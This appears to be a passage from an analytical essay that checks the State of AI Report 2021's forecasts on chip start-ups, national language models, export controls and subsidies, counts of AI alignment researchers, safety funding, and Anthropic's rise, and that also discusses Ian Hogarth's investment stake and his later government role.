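Only Graphcore was clearly bought, 21 months after the deadline. Its buyer, SoftBank, is debatable as a "large technology company" because it is mainly an investment group, although it also controls Arm. The Groq deal gave NVIDIA most of what an acquisition would have, without the kind of merger review that ended its bid for Arm.

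State of AI Report 2022 made a better forecast about these companies, predicting that NVIDIA's dominance would force a high-profile chip start-up to close or sell for less than half its last valuation. State of AI Report records this as a miss because it hadn't happened by autumn 2023, but nine months later Graphcore sold for roughly a fifth of its 2020 valuation. The 2021 forecast assumed that big companies would want to acquire chip start-ups, but for several years most preferred to buy NVIDIA's chips or design their own.

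### "Nationalised" language models

National self-sufficiency also appears in the research part of the 2021 report, applied to software. In the executive summary, Hogarth and Benaich write that large language models have become "nationalised", with each country wanting its own. Their examples are on slide 50:

- Wudao, from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, had 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as OpenAI's GPT-3.
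- HyperCLOVA, from the South Korean internet company Naver, had 204 billion parameters and learned from Korean text.
- Aleph Alpha, a German start-up, announced a model in August 2021 that was fluent in five European languages, but didn't disclose all its details.

Three models from three countries don't show that "each country" wanted one, and only the Beijing academy had close ties to a government. Naver and Aleph Alpha were private companies. The slide's title is about "democratization", and it also includes EleutherAI, an independent collective that gave its model away. Kahn offered a more careful explanation, that many companies and governments were wary of depending on OpenAI. Comparing parameter counts with GPT-3 also makes Wudao look more impressive than it was, because Wudao used only some of its parameters for each piece of text, whereas GPT-3 used all of them.

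"Nationalised" is more accurate as a forecast of where policy was heading. In August 2025 the South Korean government chose five teams, including one from Naver, to build national models with public support. Aleph Alpha, however, had stopped competing to build the largest models by 2024 and was selling software to help companies and governments use AI.

### Subsidy, shortage and export controls

The chip slides cover subsidies and shortages but not export controls. Hogarth and Benaich mention the trade war between the US and China only to explain why American politicians wanted more factories at home. China imported $350 billion worth of chips in 2020, and the US share of world chipmaking capacity had fallen from 37% in 1990 to 12%. Hogarth and Benaich present dependence on foreign suppliers as a danger to the buyer, but it also lets the supplier's government apply pressure, as the US did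 through export controls.

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of chips that exceeded certain limits on computing speed and data transfer, including NVIDIA's best AI chips. It also restricted sales of the equipment for making advanced chips. The rules could work only because China had few other suppliers of either. The US has since loosened the rules, and in December 2025 President Trump said that NVIDIA could sell its more powerful H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the revenue.

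There were clear signs of this by October 2021. Under American pressure, the Dutch government had kept ASML from shipping EUV machines to China since 2019, which the ASML slide should have mentioned. In 2020 the US stopped TSMC from making chips for the Chinese company Huawei. The 2018 edition had made a similar prediction, that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the trade war. State of AI Report lists it as a miss with the comment "Did not happen". The Huawei restrictions came about a year too late for the prediction to count as correct.

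### What the money built

The 2021 report counts more than $400 billion in investment pledges from three chipmakers. About half came from Samsung, whose $205 billion over three years also covered its drug manufacturing business. Intel pledged up to $95 billion for Europe over about a decade. TSMC made the firmest pledge, $100 billion over three years, and spent about $97 billion on plant and equipment from 2021 to 2023.

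Intel had the most trouble with its new plants. It put its main European project, a factory complex in Magdeburg, Germany, on hold in 2024 and cancelled it in July 2025. In the United States, its $3.5 billion expansion in New Mexico opened in January 2024, and the first of the two Arizona plants for which it had pledged $20 billion was making chips by October 2025. Samsung chose Taylor, Texas, for its $17 billion American plant, then postponed the opening from 2024 to 2026. TSMC's first Arizona plant began volume production in late 2024, and by March 2025 the company had raised its planned investment in the state to $165 billion.

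Hogarth and Benaich described the $52 billion CHIPS for America Act when it was still a bill. It became law in August 2022, with $39 billion for factories and a separate 25% tax credit. Intel, TSMC and Samsung won grants, and in August 2025 the government converted most of the funding not yet paid to Intel into a stake of about 10% in the company.

The subsidies helped bring the manufacture of very advanced chips back to the US, but self-sufficiency remains far off. In 2024 the Semiconductor Industry Association and Boston Consulting Group estimated that the US share of world capacity had fallen to 10% by 2022 and would reach 14% by 2032. Even the new plants in Arizona depend on EUV machines from the Netherlands.

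## Counting alignment researchers and the forecast about Anthropic

On slide 157 of the 2021 report, Hogarth and Benaich report that fewer than 100 researchers worked on alignment at seven leading AI organisations. They define alignment as long-term research on giving increasingly powerful AI goals that fit humanity's. The seven organisations include industry and academic labs, and the count excludes safety work on nearer-term problems, according to a note under the chart.

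The breakdown by organisation appears only in a chart. According to the text, DeepMind had the largest team, led by its co-founder Shane Legg. The next slide shows that alignment researchers made up the highest shares of total headcount at Anthropic (42%) and "HCAI" (36%). In an April 2023 Financial Times essay, republished by Today in the Markets as *We must slow down the race to God-like AI*, Hogarth put the share at 2% for DeepMind and about 7% for OpenAI.

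"HCAI" is probably the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, although the centre abbreviates its name as CHAI, as in its faculty director's *CHAI Progress Report* (Russell, 2022). It could also be Stanford's institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), but that institute studies AI's effects on society in general, so a 36% share for alignment would be surprising.

A high share can mean few people. At a start-up with 40 staff, 42% is 17 researchers, while at a company with 1,000 staff, 2% is 20. DeepMind could therefore have the largest team while devoting a far smaller share of its workforce to alignment than Anthropic did.

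### Fewer than 50 or fewer than 100?

The 2021 report's executive summary gives a different figure, fewer than 50 full-time safety researchers at "the major AI labs". Both figures can be true, since both are upper limits and the academic groups might account for the difference.

*Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (McAleese, 2022) allows a rough test. It estimated that DeepMind had 20 technical safety researchers, OpenAI 20, Anthropic 15 and CHAI 25, and that the field was growing by 28% a year. Working back one year at that rate gives about 43 people at the three companies, which is under 50, and 20 at CHAI. That makes about 63 at these four organisations, so the total for all seven would be under 100 if the other three had fewer than 37 between them.

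So leaving out the academic groups could explain the gap, but this isn't certain. McAleese's estimate for DeepMind alone ranges from 5 to 60. The executive summary also replaces "alignment" with "safety", a broader term that should have made the number larger. Hogarth's 2023 essay adds to the uncertainty by placing the fewer than 100 researchers at "the core AGI labs", with no mention of universities.

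### What the count left out

Slide 159 names the Alignment Research Center, Redwood Research, Ought and David Krueger's group at Cambridge as smaller groups. Redwood had 10 people. *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*, a forum survey of the field, lists 10 employees at Ought. The many independent researchers are missing too. The largest entry in McAleese's table is "Other", with about 80 people, including independents, graduate students and participants in training programmes.

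The figure of "fewer than 100" covered only seven organisations, but it was soon repeated as an estimate of the whole field. McAleese's list of earlier estimates includes a presentation, almost certainly this one, that put the number of people working full-time on technical alignment in 2021 at fewer than 100, and the list doesn't mention the limit to seven organisations. Other forum writers allowed for the people the slide omitted and took it as rough support for a total of 100 to 200. The State of AI website's page on *State of AI Report 2021*, by Benaich and Hogarth, now calls the figure a "narrow staffing estimate" that couldn't describe the whole safety field.

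Alignment researchers are hard to count even though there are so few of them, as the comments under McAleese's post show. One reader pointed out that four or five of the top authors on the Alignment Forum, a research discussion site, were already in the table under their employers. McAleese then went through the forum's authors by hand. Another reader noted that many people on CHAI's website didn't do safety research at all, and a third thought that several policy institutes had far fewer safety researchers than McAleese had listed. Anyone making a count also has to decide whether a doctoral student or a half-time researcher is one person. Because the total is so small, such decisions can change it by a large fraction.

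### Why Hogarth and Benaich wanted more researchers

The two slides before the headcount give the argument for it. One reports that a team from Cornell, Oxford and the University of Pennsylvania surveyed 524 researchers who had published at leading machine learning conferences. Of these, 68% wanted AI safety to have higher priority, compared with 49% in a 2016 survey.

This supports alignment research less than it appears to, because the survey defined safety as making sure that AI is "deployed in ways that do not harm humanity". Someone worried about biased hiring software or unreliable medical systems could support that without being interested in long-term alignment, the only work the headcount covers. The 2022 edition, partly reproduced in *LEKTsIYa 8 State of the art AI*, cites another survey with almost the same result, 69%.

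The other slide is about timing. Ajeya Cotra, an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, built a model of when "transformative AI" might be possible, meaning AI with an impact comparable to that of the industrial revolution. The reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Assume that a trained model that uses about as much computation as a human brain would probably be transformative.
2. Estimate how much computation it would take to train such a model.
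3. Project how quickly chips will get cheaper, algorithms will get more efficient and budgets will grow.
4. Find the year in which somebody would be both able and willing to pay for the training.

The model's median estimate was 2052, meaning a 50% chance that transformative AI would arrive by then. Hogarth and Benaich asked whether enough people were working to make it go well if it might arrive within 30 years. Nobody knows whether the brain is a good guide to the computation required, but the argument doesn't depend on 2052 being exactly right.

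In August 2022, Cotra's personal median forecast for transformative AI moved from about 2050 to about 2040. For anyone who accepted the argument, this made the shortage of researchers more urgent, because it left about ten fewer years to train them.

### Three hundred researchers, and later counts

A slide in the 2022 edition estimated that 300 researchers were working full-time on AI safety, without limiting the count to labs. In their launch note, Benaich and Hogarth place all 300 "at large AI labs" and compare them with the "under 100" of the year before, which would mean the number had at least tripled in a year.

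The slide is much more believable than the launch note. Thirteen days earlier, McAleese had published an estimate of about 300 technical researchers across the whole field, only 55 of them at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours had also estimated about 300, with a range of 100 to 1,500. Whatever source Benaich and Hogarth used, most of the apparent increase came from comparing a whole field with seven organisations.

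The field grew after that. In an updated count, *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, McAleese (2025) estimated the equivalent of about 600 full-time technical staff and another 500 people in policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. The technical list mistakenly includes Apart Research twice, once with 10 people and once with 40. An academic in the comments made a more serious objection, arguing that the analysis really counts people at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations. Many university researchers do similar work under other names. According to EA Crux Project's *Safety Research & Resources*, 80,000 Hours estimates that "several thousand" people work on major AI risks.

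In March 2026 the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson made a rough count of safety staff at the labs and wrote that all of them might fit on one transatlantic flight (*Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, 2026). A summary of the column by the website Mentat gives about 373 people at four labs, or 3.4% of more than 11,000 employees. About 200 were at OpenAI, and two or three were at xAI.

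| Date | What the estimate covers | People |
|---|---|---|
| October 2021 | Long-term alignment researchers at seven organisations | Under 100 |
| October 2021 | Full-time safety researchers at "the major AI labs" | Under 50 |
| September 2022 | Technical safety researchers across the field | 277 |
| September 2025 | Technical staff at active safety organisations and research groups | 620 |
| March 2026 | Safety staff at four labs | About 373 |

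Of these figures, only McAleese's two estimates are reasonably comparable, and they suggest that the number of technical researchers about doubled in three years. Olson probably counted a much wider range of jobs. Six months before Olson's column, McAleese had put OpenAI's safety staff at 25, including 10 people in governance, and OpenAI is very unlikely to have expanded the group eightfold in half a year.

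The share of people working on safety is less encouraging. Olson's 3.4% falls between the 2021 figures of 2% for DeepMind and 7% for OpenAI, even though it seems to cover more kinds of safety work. The labs employed many more safety researchers by 2026, but they had also hired many more people for other work.

### Is investment in Anthropic safety funding?

The 2021 report doesn't estimate global spending on AI safety. Its main figure for safety funding is the $124 million that Anthropic had raised from investors "with a focus on AI Safety", including Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz. The investors may have had that focus, but Anthropic planned to do its safety research on large models of its own, which are expensive to train.

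In the 2022 edition, Benaich and Hogarth compared safety funding with other AI funding. They counted Anthropic's fundraising as "Safety VC" and money for Adept, Cohere, Hugging Face, Inflection and others as capabilities funding. Even with Anthropic included, the safety total was smaller than DeepMind's 2018 operating costs. One of the two main donors they listed was Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed a month later.

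The same edition forecast that more than $100 million would go to "dedicated AI Alignment organisations" within a year. State of AI Report's scorecard counts this forecast as correct because Anthropic raised up to $4 billion in September 2023. Its essay on successful forecasts instead cites the $450 million that Anthropic had raised that May. Anthropic said the May investment would support further safety research.

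Either sum is far above $100 million, so the grade depends on whether Anthropic was a dedicated alignment organisation. By the 2021 report's figures, 58% of Anthropic's staff did not work on alignment. The 2022 edition describes Conjecture, a London start-up, as the first well-funded start-up "purely focusing on AGI alignment". Conjecture had raised only "millions", so if it was the first, Anthropic did not count as a dedicated alignment organisation.

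Counting only part of the investment doesn't justify the grade either. If 42% of the $450 million had gone to alignment, matching the share of Anthropic's staff who worked on it in 2021, that would be $189 million and the forecast would pass. At the 3.4% average that Olson found across four labs in 2026, it would be about $15 million and the forecast would fail. Neither percentage is a good measure of Anthropic's spending in 2023, when training models took a large part of the budget. A partial hit would have been a fairer grade.

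Estimates of total safety funding have the same problem. EA Crux Project's *Safety Spending at Scale* puts the total at $700 million to $1.25 billion a year, compared with more than $100 billion for making AI more capable. The site is machine-compiled, and the same passage mentions current spending of about $500 million, so its numbers are only a rough guide. *A layman friendly summary of alignment research* points out that public data don't show what companies spend on alignment. Total safety spending is at best an upper limit on that amount.

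### Anthropic as a third pole

Hogarth and Benaich had good reasons to take Anthropic seriously in 2021. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had led OpenAI's work on GPT-2 and GPT-3. Tom Brown had built the system for training models across many machines, and Chris Olah was known for working out what individual parts of neural networks do. Other founders and early staff had run OpenAI's policy and safety work. The founders set Anthropic up as a public benefit corporation, a company legally committed to a public purpose as well as to its shareholders. They also planned to give a committee with no financial ties to the company the final say on who sat on its board.

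The report forecast that within 12 months Anthropic would publish work "on the level of GPT, Dota, AlphaGo" and so become the third centre of AGI research, after OpenAI and DeepMind. OpenAI had built GPT and the system that beat professional players at the video game Dota 2, and DeepMind had built AlphaGo, which beat the best human Go players. Anthropic's team had the ability, but a year was very little time for a new company to match the results that had made its rivals famous.

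Anthropic did publish substantial research that year. One project studied "induction heads", parts of a transformer that find an earlier occurrence of a sequence and continue the text in the same way. The researchers found that induction heads appear during a sudden shift in training, at the same time as models get better at learning from examples in their input. They suggested that induction heads might account for most of this ability in large models too. The work mattered a great deal to people trying to understand neural networks, but it didn't have the reach of GPT-3 or AlphaGo. Benaich and Hogarth were fair to give "Not yet" as the reason for their "no".

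The grade is a poor measure of how close Anthropic was. Anthropic had trained an early version of its chatbot, Claude, by the summer of 2022 but chose not to release it until March 2023, after OpenAI's ChatGPT had made chatbots famous.

As of December 2026, the strongest publicly available models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which now owns all of DeepMind's work. Anthropic has become the third pole that Hogarth and Benaich expected, but later than they predicted. Their ASML forecast also came true late, though Anthropic was a start-up in its first year when they picked it.

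Anthropic's success complicates the argument about headcount. In 2021 it had the largest share of its people working on alignment of any lab, so one might have expected its growth to shift the balance towards safety. But it also added another strong competitor to the race to build AGI. In the essay on Today in the Markets, Hogarth described this race as the central danger and complained that private companies were running it without democratic oversight.

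### Hogarth's stake and public role

Hogarth owned part of Anthropic when the 2021 report predicted its rise. His stake is a reason to be careful with the slides about the company, which rely heavily on its own description of its aims. It may also have influenced the choice of statistics, since Anthropic ranks first by share of headcount but DeepMind ranks first by number of researchers. The report includes both rankings, though, and Benaich and Hogarth marked the third-pole forecast as a failure when they could have argued for a "sort of".

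The $100 million forecast is more troubling. Counting an investment in Anthropic as money for alignment turned a doubtful forecast into a success and presented the company as a safety organisation. Hogarth disclosed his stake in the company again in the 2022 edition, but the scorecard entry doesn't mention it.

Hogarth's public statements did not simply promote an investment. The April 2023 essay disclosed the Anthropic stake and argued for slowing down the companies trying to build AGI, including Anthropic. One of its proposals would have badly hurt Anthropic's business by confining such work to a highly secure facility and allowing commercial use only once a system was provably safe. Hogarth had also signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4.

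Two months after the essay, the British government appointed Hogarth to chair its new Foundation Model Taskforce, which had £100 million to work on the safety of advanced AI. As a condition, Hogarth agreed to give up personal holdings in companies building foundation models. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, with Hogarth still as chair, and later the AI Security Institute. In McAleese's 2025 count, it has 50 technical staff, more than any other organisation, while Anthropic has 40.
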